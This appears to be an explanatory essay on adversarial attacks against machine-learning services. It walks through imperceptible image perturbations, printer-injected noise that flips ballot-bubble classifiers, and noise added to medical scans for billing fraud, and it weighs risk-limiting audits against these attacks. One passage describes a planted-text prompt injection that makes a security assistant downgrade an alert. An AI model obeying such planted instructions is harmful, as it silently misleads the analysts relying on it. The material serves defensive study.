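# Do attacks that people cannot see threaten the integrity of services built on machine learning?

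## The argument, and what integrity means for an automated service

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on software that learns from examples, and of defences against them. Organisations now use such software to sort, read and rank a great deal of material. A developer gathers examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers mostly agree with the known ones. The organisation then runs the model on new material, such as a scanned form or a job application. The model may make few errors on ordinary material, but an attacker can send other material and keep searching for an input that causes an error useful to the attacker.

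Some of these attacks leave a person nothing to notice. A photograph looks the same as before and gets a different label; a document carries text that software extracts and no reader sees. Hence the worry that people can no longer trust what such services report. Put as an argument, the worry needs four premises:

1. An attacker can alter an input, or the data that shaped the model, without people noticing.
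2. The alteration changes the model's output in the way the attacker wants.
3. People, or other machines, act on that output.
4. No other check catches the change in time.

All four claims have to hold at once in the same service. A researcher can test the claims about inputs and outputs with just a model and some images, and much of the literature reports such tests. Who acts on an output, and what else they consult first, depends on staff, procedures and records, which differ from one service to the next.

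### Integrity, and where it can fail

Security engineers commonly divide what a system must protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* applies this division to an image-sharing site that uses a model to filter out depictions of violence. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access private posts, the training images or the workings of the filter. Availability means that the service stays up and useful. An attacker can damage availability by flooding the filter with uploads, or by corrupting the training data until the filter flags almost everything or almost nothing. Integrity means that only authorised people can create or change information. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, uses nearly the same division. According to the OECD, it groups attackers' aims under availability,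 integrity and privacy.

Defining integrity as a rule about who may change what does not quite cover invisible attacks. Suppose a user retouches his own picture very slightly so that a filter will let it through, uploads it, and succeeds. He had every right to edit and upload the picture, and nobody broke into anything, but the filter still gave the answer he had chosen. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018), a survey of security in machine learning, covers this case because it defines an attack on integrity by its result, which is outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing.

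In his essay *The Age of Integrity* (2025), the computer security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes two senses of integrity. In the narrow sense, it means that nobody has tampered with data in transit or in storage. In the broad sense, it means that data is correct from the moment it is collected, through every later use, until somebody deletes it. The broad sense also covers honest mistakes. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* includes accidents among its examples, such as the single mistaken command that caused Facebook's 2021 outage. For judging attacks, a definition broader than the first and narrower than the second works better: a service has integrity when its outputs follow from true, unaltered information and the intended procedure, and not from an outsider's hidden influence.

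Under this definition, an ordinary misclassification is a fault in the service but not a breach of its integrity. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) make a similar distinction for security testers who try to break into systems. They count a wrong output as penetration only if an adversary has a feasible path to it, the tester has stated what that adversary can do, the behaviour is observable, and it violates something the service exists to achieve.

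Integrity can fail at four places. The input is the familiar one: somebody retouches the image, or sticks something on the object before the camera photographs it. An attacker can also alter the model, for instance by slipping examples into its training data, and the inputs that arrive later may then be perfectly genuine. A single output can be wrong for either of these reasons, or because someone tampers with the result on its way out of the software. And then there is the decision or record that people build on many outputs, such as a count, a ranking or a forecast. (Schneier's own list in *The Age of Integrity* also has the feedback that flows from a model's use back into the model.)

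A failure at one of these places need not cause a failure at the next. Papernot and his co-authors trace a traffic sign through a driverless car, from the camera to a digital image, then to a set of class probabilities and finally to the brakes. An altered sign may lose its effect when the camera captures it. A wrong label may never affect the brakes if the car also consults a map. Fifty wrong outputs in a million may not change the result of a count unless it is close. Papernot and his co-authors describe the model's security as necessary but not sufficient for the security of the system around it.

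A service can also fail while every component stays intact. Allahbakhsh and colleagues give a hypothetical example, an assistant in a security operations centre that summarises alerts and recommends how severe each one is. An attacker plants instructions in a text that the assistant later retrieves. The attacker steals no credentials and changes no database, so an audit of the servers would find nothing wrong. But if the assistant treats the text as an instruction rather than as evidence, it may downgrade a serious incident, and no analyst hears of it.

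### How small changes add up

To software, a greyscale image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. Call that list x. An adversarial perturbation is a second list, d, which the attacker adds to the first:

x′ = x + d, where every entry of d lies between −ε and +ε.

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the most an attacker can change any one pixel. It doesn't limit how many pixels change, so the attacker can alter all of them.

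The simplest kind of model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. If the total, or score, is above zero it reports one label, and if the score is below zero it reports the other. Take an image of 10,000 pixels, 100 by 100, and weights whose average absolute size is 0.01. Let the attacker shift every pixel by 0.01, brighter or darker, whichever pushes the score in the harmful direction. One pixel then moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on average, which is next to nothing. But there are 10,000 of them and they all push the same way, so the score moves by

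0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

A score of −0.5 becomes +0.5 and the label flips. If the model converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability of the attacker's label rises from 38% to 62%. No pixel changes by more than a hundredth of the range from black to white, or two to three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form. If an image has n pixels, the weights have an average absolute value of m, and each pixel can change by at most ε, the attacker can move the score by ε × m × n. The attacker can therefore move the score further on a larger image with the same limit per pixel, provided the weights do not shrink in proportion. Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If the 10,000 shifts go up or down at random, they mostly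 cancel, and with equal weights the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore handle a grainy photograph well but fail on a clean-looking one that an attacker has altered.

Neural networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are linear enough. Designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such parts are easier to train. For every pixel, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening it would raise the model's error, then shifts the pixel by ε in that direction. This is a white-box attack because it requires access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs and must either send the service many queries or prepare the image on another model and hope it also works on the target. Linearity may not be the whole explanation. The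 chapter *Security and Privacy* says more generally that training yields only an approximation of the intended boundary between classes, and attackers look for places where the two differ.

The experiments that started this line of research used networks that are long outdated, and their numbers are of historical interest. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a label of their choosing. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of quite different photographs "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 over 64 examples, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits left one model 51% correct,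 while perturbations computed for that model, with less than a tenth of the noise's strength, reduced its accuracy to zero.

They also found that an image prepared for one model often fooled another. Digits altered to defeat one model produced error rates in the others from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. A black-box attack could therefore be reliable for one pair of models and only a nuisance for another, a difference that an average error rate would hide.

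A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave to a photograph. They used a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. At a budget of 0.25, a maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Its robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs a model still classifies correctly, was 10.6%. Training on attacked images raised it to 82.1% against the same attack.

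In the digit experiments, a shift of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, and anybody can see it. Goodfellow and his co-authors defended the choice by arguing that digits are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read them easily. That is reasonable, but it means the 89.4% figure is evidence about changes that preserve an image's meaning. Only the GoogLeNet picture is evidence about changes people cannot see.

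### Three meanings of "undetectable"

When people call an attack undetectable they may have any of three things in mind, and each calls for a different remedy.

The change may be too faint for an unaided eye or ear to detect. Researchers usually use a number such as ε as a proxy for perception, but it is a rough guide at best. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a large change by any such measure, though a viewer would barely notice it, and that two images equally far from an original can differ dramatically in how altered they look. Whether observers spot a difference also depends on how much time they have and whether they have a motive to look for one. A claim of imperceptibility is therefore more credible when somebody has asked people, as in the ballot research,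 where an expert panel set the limits of visibility. Gilmer and colleagues prefer the word "indistinguishable" because it makes clear that the test is a comparison with the original, which somebody reviewing incoming material usually doesn't have.

The change may also lie in a channel that people do not read. The standard case is hidden text in a document, which the software extracts even though the page on the screen does not show it. The attacker can insert whole paragraphs, because what hides the text is the way people view the file, not their eyesight. For the same reason, a person can find the change without any special skill once somebody displays what the software extracted.

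In the remaining case, the change is in plain view but looks genuine. Gilmer and his co-authors call this a non-suspicious input. In their example, cameras at a site compare faces with a list of banned people, while guards who don't know the banned faces watch the entrance for odd behaviour. A good disguise gets a banned person past both. Audio attacks can fall in between. They describe one experiment in which listeners heard unintelligible noise that devices interpreted as commands, and a later one that hid the command in a recording 99% similar to the original. They say the room and the noises people expect there determine which of the two a listener would find less suspicious.

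Closer inspection may help a reviewer find a faint perturbation if they have the original, or hidden text if they open the right view. It does little against a plausible forgery. To catch one, the reviewer needs an independent check, a comparison with a record, measurement or reading that the attacker did not alter. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* recommends such safeguards for inputs, including cryptographic signatures on sensor data and several input channels that an operator can compare. Statistical detectors are another option, but they have often failed against attackers who know how they work.

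### Do faint perturbations leave people unaffected?

Changes to an image that are called imperceptible can still have some effect on people as well as machines. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) first showed 38 people images briefly and had them choose between each image's true class and the class toward which the perturbation pushed. The participants erred more often than they did on control images, which carried the same perturbation upside down. The perturbation could be large, up to 32 of 256 brightness levels, so people may have erred simply because it covered up parts of the picture they needed.

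Later experiments addressed this difficulty by using budgets between 2 and 16 levels and no time limit. In the most telling one, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, each perturbed toward a different class, and picked the version that looked more like one of those classes. For example, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Participants' choices for the same pair of images changed with the class named in the question, so they were not just picking the more damaged picture. At a budget of 2 levels, they chose the version that the networks predicted on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice on 85.3%.

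Earlier studies disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people could anticipate the labels machines would give to a wide range of such images, including some that resemble television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak, varied considerably between images and participants, and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. Many of the images in this dispute were visibly strange. The side-by-side experiments used perturbations closer to the faint ones that Szegedy and colleagues had described, and found a real but very small effect. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that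 perturbations averaged over several networks contain shapes people can recognise, in one case a frog, which may explain the effect.

This changes little for the four premises. A bias of two percentage points in a forced choice does not mean people can tell that an image has been altered, so it does not help a reviewer. If anything, it slightly undermines human review, because the perturbation biases the reviewer toward the machine's mistake, but the effect is weak. When Veerabadran and colleagues had people classify single images, participants made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. The researchers also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that a weak bias could add up across a large population, for example by altering how people respond to a politician's photograph.

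### The objection that invisibility matters only if somebody is looking

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the emphasis on invisible changes has much to do with security. They looked for a real product, service or system that somebody would want to attack and where the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original, but they found no compelling example, including among those offered in other papers. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which takes no expertise and works in any light. If a driver alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, people can still review the photograph, and the misreading may only guarantee that they do. A doctored cheque that makes a cash machine read a larger sum fails when a bank teller compares the image with the transaction, so an old-fashioned forgery might work better.

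Gilmer and his co-authors backed this up with an experiment on handwritten digits. The best defence of the time held up against changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, and other researchers had tried hard to break it within that limit. Gilmer's team ignored the limit and altered the background as much as they liked, leaving the digit itself legible. The defended model got every one of these images wrong, so a defence tuned to invisible changes had not protected it against visible ones. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at random and needed a median of six tries to find an error.

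The paper that raises this objection concedes that an attacker often gains from subtlety, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone finds it. The paper also claims only that no compelling case had been found by July 2018, before language models that retrieve other people's documents were in common use. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with the others on a related point. They reasoned that a model with more errors overall is easier to attack. He replied that for security the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them, and carry them over from one model to another. Small computed perturbations do well on all three, whether or not the attacker needs them to be invisible.

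The objection is still a good one, and some later writing supports it. *Security and Privacy* concedes that the real-world impact of adversarial examples is not obvious, since nearly all the sophisticated attacks on particular models come from academics who wanted to show that they were feasible, while spammers have relied for decades on misspelt words and trial and error. Whether the objection holds for a particular service depends on who looks at the input before anybody acts on the output, and what they can compare the input with.

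If nobody reviews the input, a crude alteration would work as well as an invisible one. The premise that people don't notice the attack is then trivially true, and the weakness is the lack of review. If a reviewer has a trustworthy record to check against, as the bank teller does, even a perfectly invisible alteration may achieve nothing. Invisibility helps the attacker most when a person looks at the file or picture, sees only its surface, and approves it.

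## Ballots read by an image classifier

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) and *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) describe attacks on common image classifiers that the researchers trained themselves on pictures of ballot bubbles. As far as they know, none of these models counts votes in a US election. The researchers wanted to measure the risk before a manufacturer adopts such a model. The two teams share several members, so the later study extends the earlier one and does not independently confirm it.

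Most American voters mark a paper ballot by hand, and a scanner counts it. The scanner photographs the sheet, aligns the image with a reference copy, crops out each bubble and decides whether it is blank or marked. Older optical machines tell the two apart by measuring reflected light, since a filled bubble absorbs more of it. A trained classifier might classify ticks, crosses and places where a pen rested more accurately. Barretto and colleagues proposed the idea in 2021 and reached up to 99.9% accuracy on hand-labelled ballots.

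### The compromised printer

In both studies, the attacker has broken into a company that prints ballots. Kamal and colleagues describe these companies as traditionally small and without strong security teams. Before the election, the attacker adds faint noise to the bubble beside a favoured candidate so that the classifier will read the empty bubble as marked. Printed bubbles are supposed to be identical, so one noise pattern can work on every ballot. Both teams also assume a white-box attack, which they consider realistic because the current federal guidelines for voting equipment, VVSG 2.0, require manufacturers to disclose how their machines classify marks.

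The noise can add a mark but can't remove one, because voters fill in their bubbles after the ballots are printed. If a voter skips the race, the machine records a vote that nobody cast. If she picks the favoured candidate, her pen covers the noise and her vote counts as usual. If she picks the opponent, the machine finds two marks in one race, an overvote, and should return the ballot to her. She can then ask for a new ballot or resubmit the same one. If she resubmits it, neither candidate gets her vote. In the experience of Mahmood and colleagues, voters often do this.

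Their worked example shows how little success an attacker needs. Suppose 45% of ballots in a state legislative race are for the leader, 43% are for her opponent and 12% leave the race blank, as in Nevada in 2020. Every ballot has noise in the opponent's bubble, and the classifier misreads a tenth of these bubbles. The opponent gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots. The machine also returns 4.5% of all ballots to the leader's supporters as overvotes, and if three in ten of those voters resubmit the same sheet, she loses another 1.35 points. Her lead of 2 points becomes a deficit of about 0.55. The team aimed for half a point because closer results often trigger a recount by hand. (They started from shares of 41.5% and 39.5%, which leave 7% of the ballots unaccounted for. The corrected shares used here give nearly the same swing.)

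A robust accuracy of 90% would be excellent in most image research, but it is too low to protect the result of a close election. Close races are common enough to matter. In 2020, 21 of 776 state legislative races in five battleground states had margins below 2%.

The attacker in this example risks being noticed, though. In a race with 34,000 ballots, the Nevada average, the machine would return about 1,500 ballots to people who knew they had marked only one candidate. Some of them would get a second ballot with the same fault. Mahmood and colleagues expect repeated requests for new ballots to arouse suspicion, which gives the attacker a reason to alter fewer ballots. The risk comes only from voters who feed in their own ballots, since people who vote by post are not there when the scanner reads the sheet.

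### How faint the noise had to be

Kamal and colleagues asked six US election security experts to judge how much noise a voter would fail to notice. For each of six attacks and four models, the experts reviewed printed bubbles at increasing noise levels, and each picked the level they considered undetectable. The team adopted the most common answer for each attack. The experts probably set stricter limits than voters at a polling station would, because they knew to look for noise and could compare a faint example with a stronger one beside it.

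The attacks differ mainly in how they measure the perturbation budget. One caps the change to any single pixel, as in the formula for ε, and the panel set this limit at 16 of 255 brightness levels. Another caps the sum of all the changes. A bubble image has 2,000 pixels, so the panel's limit of 20 lets the attacker change each pixel by an average of 1% of the brightness range, or make larger changes to a few pixels. A third caps the square root of the summed squares, which penalises large changes to individual pixels more heavily. The remaining attacks restrict how many pixels change. At the panel's limits, two of these could alter only one pixel, and they had little effect once the images were printed.

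The smallest of the four models was a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier with 2,001 adjustable numbers, and the largest was CaiT, an image transformer with almost 57 million. The other two were convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20. For each model, attack and noise level, the team prepared 1,000 bubbles, half blank and half filled, for a total of 144,000. They printed each bubble on an office laser printer, scanned it, and ran the scan through a separate network trained to remove printing noise before passing it to the classifier.

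### What printing did to the attacks

On screen, every model failed under at least one attack at the panel's limits. The results varied much more when the ballots were printed. The table gives the share of printed bubbles that each model classified correctly, first without alteration and then under whichever attack worked best.

| Model | Printed, no attack | Strongest attack, digital | Strongest attack, printed |
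|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| VGG-16 | 0.972 | 0.000 | 0.708 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.976 | 0.000 | 0.971 |
| CaiT | 0.994 | 0.498 | 0.501 |

ResNet-20 misread every altered bubble on screen. After the bubbles were printed and scanned, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 0.971, about the same as with no attack. A laser printer cannot print grey, so it imitates grey with patterns of black dots (dithering), and scanning adds further errors. Dithering and scanning errors both disturb the small, coordinated changes the attack depends on.

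CaiT's result barely changed. Kamal and colleagues compared the digital and printed noise on three standard measures of similarity, and none correlated strongly with the attack's success once printed. How faithfully the noise prints therefore does not fully explain the results, and a tester has to print the ballots to find out whether an attack works on them.

A classifier with a robust accuracy of 0.5 may be misreading every blank bubble, the only kind a dishonest printer can alter. For example, if it reads 500 altered blank bubbles as marked and 500 filled bubbles correctly, it scores 0.5, the same as it would by guessing. Kamal and colleagues describe this pattern as common. They do not split their printed results by class, but the 2025 study tested printed blank bubbles separately. With changes of up to 16 brightness levels, CaiT read only 13.6% of them correctly, ResNet-20 96.2%, and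 VGG-16 all of them.

CaiT's figure of 0.501 needs correcting. It comes from the attack that limits the sum of the changes, at a level of 20. That level was the experts' most common answer across all four models, but for CaiT all six experts chose 4 or lower. At 4, CaiT's robust accuracy is 0.746. CaiT is still weak against the attack that limits the summed squares, which lowers its robust accuracy to 0.503 at a level that four of the six experts accepted. VGG-16's figure of 0.708 also used more noise than four of the experts allowed, and at the next lower level its robust accuracy is 0.944.

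ResNet-20's good result on printed ballots is weaker evidence than it looks. Mahmood and colleagues computed their perturbations from the classifier alone, not the network that cleans up the scans, and they note that a future attack could include it. An adaptive attacker could also allow for the noise the printer adds. Commercial offset printing is less noisy than an office laser printer and might preserve more of the perturbation. But officials print extra ballots on ordinary printers when they run out, so a working classifier has to handle both kinds.

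The same study shows how a weak attack can make a model appear safe. When the team ran a standard attack against one version of ResNet-20, its robust accuracy stayed at 1.000 even when the attacker could turn any pixel fully black or white. The model can't be that robust, since an attacker with that much freedom could draw a filled bubble. Its probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly those values, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. When the team used the model's raw scores instead, robust accuracy under the same limit on pixel changes fell to zero.

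Greater robustness also came with lower accuracy. Kamal and colleagues trained a second version of each model only on cleanly filled and blank bubbles. The support vector machine trained this way withstood all six attacks on screen at the panel's limits, but it misread almost 10% of a test set that included ticks, crosses and pen rests. The version trained on such marks misread about 2% of that set but was easy to attack. Voters do make these marks, so election officials could hardly choose the more robust version.

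### How many ballots would change a result

Kamal and colleagues also calculated how many altered ballots it would take to overturn a race. Let p_b be the share of voters who choose candidate B, the rightful winner, and let Δ be B's margin over candidate A. With p_b = 0.49 and Δ = 0.02, B has 49% of the ballots, A has 47%, and 4% are blank. The attacker puts noise in A's bubble on some ballots. Kamal and colleagues assume that the classifier reads every altered bubble as filled, even when the voter leaves it empty, and that officials discard overvotes.

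An ordinary ballot adds 0.02 votes to B's lead on average. On an altered ballot, a vote for B becomes an overvote and counts for nothing, while a blank becomes a vote for A and a vote for A stays as it is. An altered ballot therefore gives A a vote 51% of the time and never gives B one, so on average it subtracts 0.51 from B's lead. Replacing an ordinary ballot with an altered one costs B 0.02 + 0.51 = 0.53 votes. The race is tied when the altered share of ballots reaches

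Δ / (1 + Δ − p_b) = 0.02 / 0.53 ≈ 0.038, or about 3.8%.

With 100,000 ballots, B's true lead is 2,000 votes and the attacker needs to alter about 3,774 ballots. Roughly 1,774 of these go to people who vote for A anyway. The machine misreads the other 2,000, turning about 1,849 votes for B into overvotes and about 151 blanks into votes for A. The share of all ballots misread, about 2%, equals the margin because each misread ballot moves the margin by exactly one vote.

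At these figures, the attack only produces a tie on average. Because chance decides which voters receive the altered ballots, an attacker who wants a 95% probability of winning needs a few more of them. For 100,000 ballots, the team's formula gives about 4.7%.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If every voter whose ballot is read as an overvote gets a clean one and votes again, the attacker gains only from the blank ballots. With 4% of voters skipping the race, the attacker would then have to alter half of all ballots to erase a 2% lead, and about a quarter of all voters would have their ballots returned. The success rate matters as much. ResNet-20 misread 29 of 1,000 printed bubbles under the strongest attack. Even if all 29 were among the 500 blank bubbles, the success rate would be 5.8%, and the attacker would have to alter about 65% of the ballots, compared with 3.8% if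 every attack succeeded.

### Checking the paper by hand

The noise that misleads the classifier is too faint to affect a person, who sees a single filled bubble, or none, and reads the altered ballot as the voter intended. Because the attacker had to keep the noise invisible, people can use the paper ballots as an independent check on the classifier.

Suppose the machine has misread 2% of the ballots, and auditors draw ballots at random and compare each with the machine's reading of it. Each draw has a 98% chance of showing no error, so the chance that 149 draws all show none is 0.98^149, or about 4.9%. Auditors who check 149 ballots therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This is nearly the same whether there are 30,000 ballots or ten million. A closer race needs a larger sample because the attacker can overturn it with fewer misreadings. For a 1% margin, auditors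 need to check 299 ballots.

An audit can find errors even when the reported winner really won. Some voters mark bubbles so lightly that a scanner misses them, and some rest a pen where they didn't mean to vote. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, write that auditors should expect an occasional discrepancy of one vote. An audit has to take discrepancies into account to be useful, but a rule that overturned a result after just one would overturn many correct results.

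A risk-limiting audit deals with this by letting the sample grow. Officials choose a risk limit, which is the largest chance they will accept that the audit stops early when the reported outcome is wrong. They keep examining ballots until the evidence for the outcome is strong enough, and if it never is, they count every ballot by hand and the hand count replaces the machine's result. For a risk limit of 10%, and considering only one-vote errors that favoured the reported winner, Lindeman and Stark give a rule simple enough for observers to check with a pencil. The audit can stop once the number of ballots examined reaches

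(4.8 + 1.4 × errors) / reported margin.

With a reported margin of 2% and no errors, the requirement is 240 ballots. It rises to 310 if one stray mark helped the winner.

Under the printer attack, errors raise the number of ballots the audit requires faster than the auditors can examine them. Suppose B won by 2 points but the machine reports A ahead by half a point, which takes misreadings on 2.5% of the ballots. The rule first requires 960 ballots, which would contain about 24 errors, and those errors raise the requirement to 7,680. Each further ballot the auditors examine raises it by seven on average, so the audit almost certainly ends in a full hand count. The auditors do not need to know that anyone tampered with the printing, and they may never learn the cause, since the audit only tests whether the outcome is right.

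All this assumes that officials have kept the ballots safe. If they can't show that nobody added, removed or altered ballots after the vote, the audit might be "mere theater", as Lindeman and Stark put it.

### Finding the right sheet of paper

The small samples above depend on matching each paper ballot with its own machine reading. Stark (2023) notes in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* that many voting systems cannot provide that link, partly because of the secret ballot. Where voters feed in their own ballots, the sheets drop into a bin in no particular order, and the machine exports its records in random order so that nobody can work out who voted how. Many modern machines can print a random identifier on each ballot as it goes in, but an auditor has to look through half a batch on average to find a particular one.

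Audits that don't compare individual ballots with the machine's readings need more ballots. In a polling audit, officials draw ballots and check whether the reported winner is ahead among them. Lindeman and Stark expect this to take 120 ballots when the winner has 60% of the vote but 3,860 when she has 52%. Officials can also count whole batches and compare the subtotals with the reported ones. For a 1% margin in Connecticut and a risk limit of 5%, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) estimate in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that the batch method takes over 500,000 ballots and the ballot-by-ballot method around 1,200.

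The proposed method reverses the search. The auditor pulls a random ballot from the pile, reads its identifier and looks up the machine's record, which is easy to find. But a corrupted machine could print the same identifier on many ballots. Those ballots would all point to one accurate record, leaving false records that no ballot in the pile would lead to, so the method also tests for repeated identifiers. At a 1% margin in Connecticut, it needs 55% fewer ballots than the best polling audits, though still more than an ordinary ballot-by-ballot comparison.

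Before drawing the first ballot, auditors need a trustworthy list of how many ballots are in each batch, and they usually get it by counting them all. Fuller and colleagues estimate that in large states with moderate margins, this counting takes 95% to 99% of the audit time. They suggest weighing or measuring the stacks, comparing these rough estimates with the machine's totals, and counting only a random selection of batches exactly. In their model of a California race with a 3% margin, this shortens a ballot-by-ballot audit by a factor of about 438. No state has yet shown this saving in practice.

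### Where the check is missing

Hand checks protect only the elections that have them. According to the MIT Election Lab, all 50 states and Washington, D.C. conduct some audit of the count, but as of August 2026 only seven states required risk-limiting audits, while 36 required traditional ones. In June 2026, six states did not require any post-election audit, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *Post Election Audits Required*. The Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) notes that there is no national standard, and methods vary.

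An audit that samples whole precincts can miss this attack more easily than one that samples single ballots. A traditional audit often examines a fixed share of precincts, such as the 1% that Lindeman and Stark describe in California, however close the race. An attacker who controls a printer may be able to choose where the altered ballots go. If they all go to 10 precincts out of 200 and officials check two at random, the audit has a 90% chance of missing all ten. Drawing single ballots from the whole race avoids this problem, since 2% of the ballots are misread wherever they are.

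According to the 2025 study, about 4 to 5% of US voting equipment records votes directly, without paper, so neither the printer attack nor its remedy is possible on those machines.

### Publishing the model

The disclosure rule that makes the white-box attack realistic exists because voters and losing candidates have good reason to ask how a machine decides what counts as a mark. In 2025, Mahmood and colleagues noted that no tabulator manufacturer had yet obtained certification under VVSG 2.0, so details of the classification methods were unavailable. They called for vendors to be more open, even though their own attack relied on such openness.

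Experiments on general image classifiers suggest that disclosing information about a model can make it easier to attack. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 models, preparing each altered image on a substitute for the target. Attacks worked better when the substitute matched the target, with both trained to resist attacks or neither. A mismatch lowered the attacks' success rate by about 49 percentage points on average against unprotected models on one standard set of images, and by about 5 points or more against protected ones. Announcing that a model has a defence can therefore help an attacker choose the right substitute.

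Keeping the classifier secret might protect better against a dishonest printer than against most attackers. The printer has to choose a noise pattern before the election and gets one attempt, without being able to run trial ballots through the machine. Neither ballot study measured how well noise made for one bubble classifier works on another, so it is unknown how much protection secrecy would give.

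But secrecy would also prevent outsiders from testing an election classifier as these two teams tested theirs. VVSG 2.0 also requires voting systems to be software independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. Where officials meet that requirement with paper ballots and audit them properly, an attacker who has studied the published model can still corrupt the first count but is unlikely to put the wrong candidate in office. In a state that doesn't check the paper, publishing the model does help an attacker, and keeping it secret would protect the count only until somebody obtained a copy or built a close enough substitute.

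## Medical images altered before diagnosis

Some attacks on medical images change a model's answer about a scan, but a doctor who examines the scan can still see whether disease is present. A second reading can correct the error, provided the second reader judges the image and doesn't simply accept the model's answer. An audit can correct a tampered ballot count for the same reason, because the printed noise leaves the voter's own mark intact. Other attacks alter what the scan shows so convincingly that a careful doctor also reaches the wrong diagnosis.

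### Noise that changes only the classifier's answer

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on the best published medical systems of the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. For each test image, the team repeated the pixel-shifting step of Goodfellow and colleagues 20 times, with a perturbation budget of 0.02. In the white-box attack they used the classifier itself to compute the noise, and in the black-box attack they used a separately trained model with the same architecture. The table gives the share of images each classifier labelled correctly.

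| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| White-box noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box noise | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

The black-box attacker in this test knew the target's architecture and used the same one for the substitute. Finlayson and his co-authors thought this realistic for medicine, where most successful systems start from one of a few standard networks and developers are likely to publish which one. They described the noise as imperceptible based on their own judgement, not a test with doctors.

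The researchers also tested a visible patch, computed to work on any image. Even the black-box version reduced accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks, while an ordinary patch, cut from the image the model classified with the highest confidence, left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%. An eye doctor could attach such a patch to the camera lens without having to alter a file.

"There's way more effective ways to kill a person" than by altering a medical image, Finlayson said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued that the likelier motive is money. American insurers mostly pay for each service, and some doctors already bill for more expensive services than they performed. The article puts medical fraud at $250 billion. One Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after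 more than 3,000 unnecessary operations.

Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if its classifier labels the mole malignant. A dishonest dermatologist might first send in pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer starts checking that each picture shows the right patient, he can add noise to the genuine picture instead. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms the disease could save money by adding noise that makes the classifier label mild cases negative. If a regulator lets software measure tumours, a drug company could likewise add noise to scans taken after treatment. They all handle the images legitimately, so none of them has to break into anything.

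These examples partly answer the objection of Gilmer and colleagues that attackers seldom need invisible changes. The dermatologist needs the change to be invisible because an auditor may look at the picture later. But an auditor who sees a plainly harmless mole will still question the operation, whatever the classifier reported, so Finlayson and colleagues expected fraudsters to choose borderline cases, where even specialists disagree.

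Borderline cases can be common. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had a radiologist and two residents grade 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. The study excluded every image that the original readers had graded as doubtful, but the new panel gave 23 of the 50 that grade. Adding noise to such an image removes none of the evidence, but a second reader still has no clear answer to recover.

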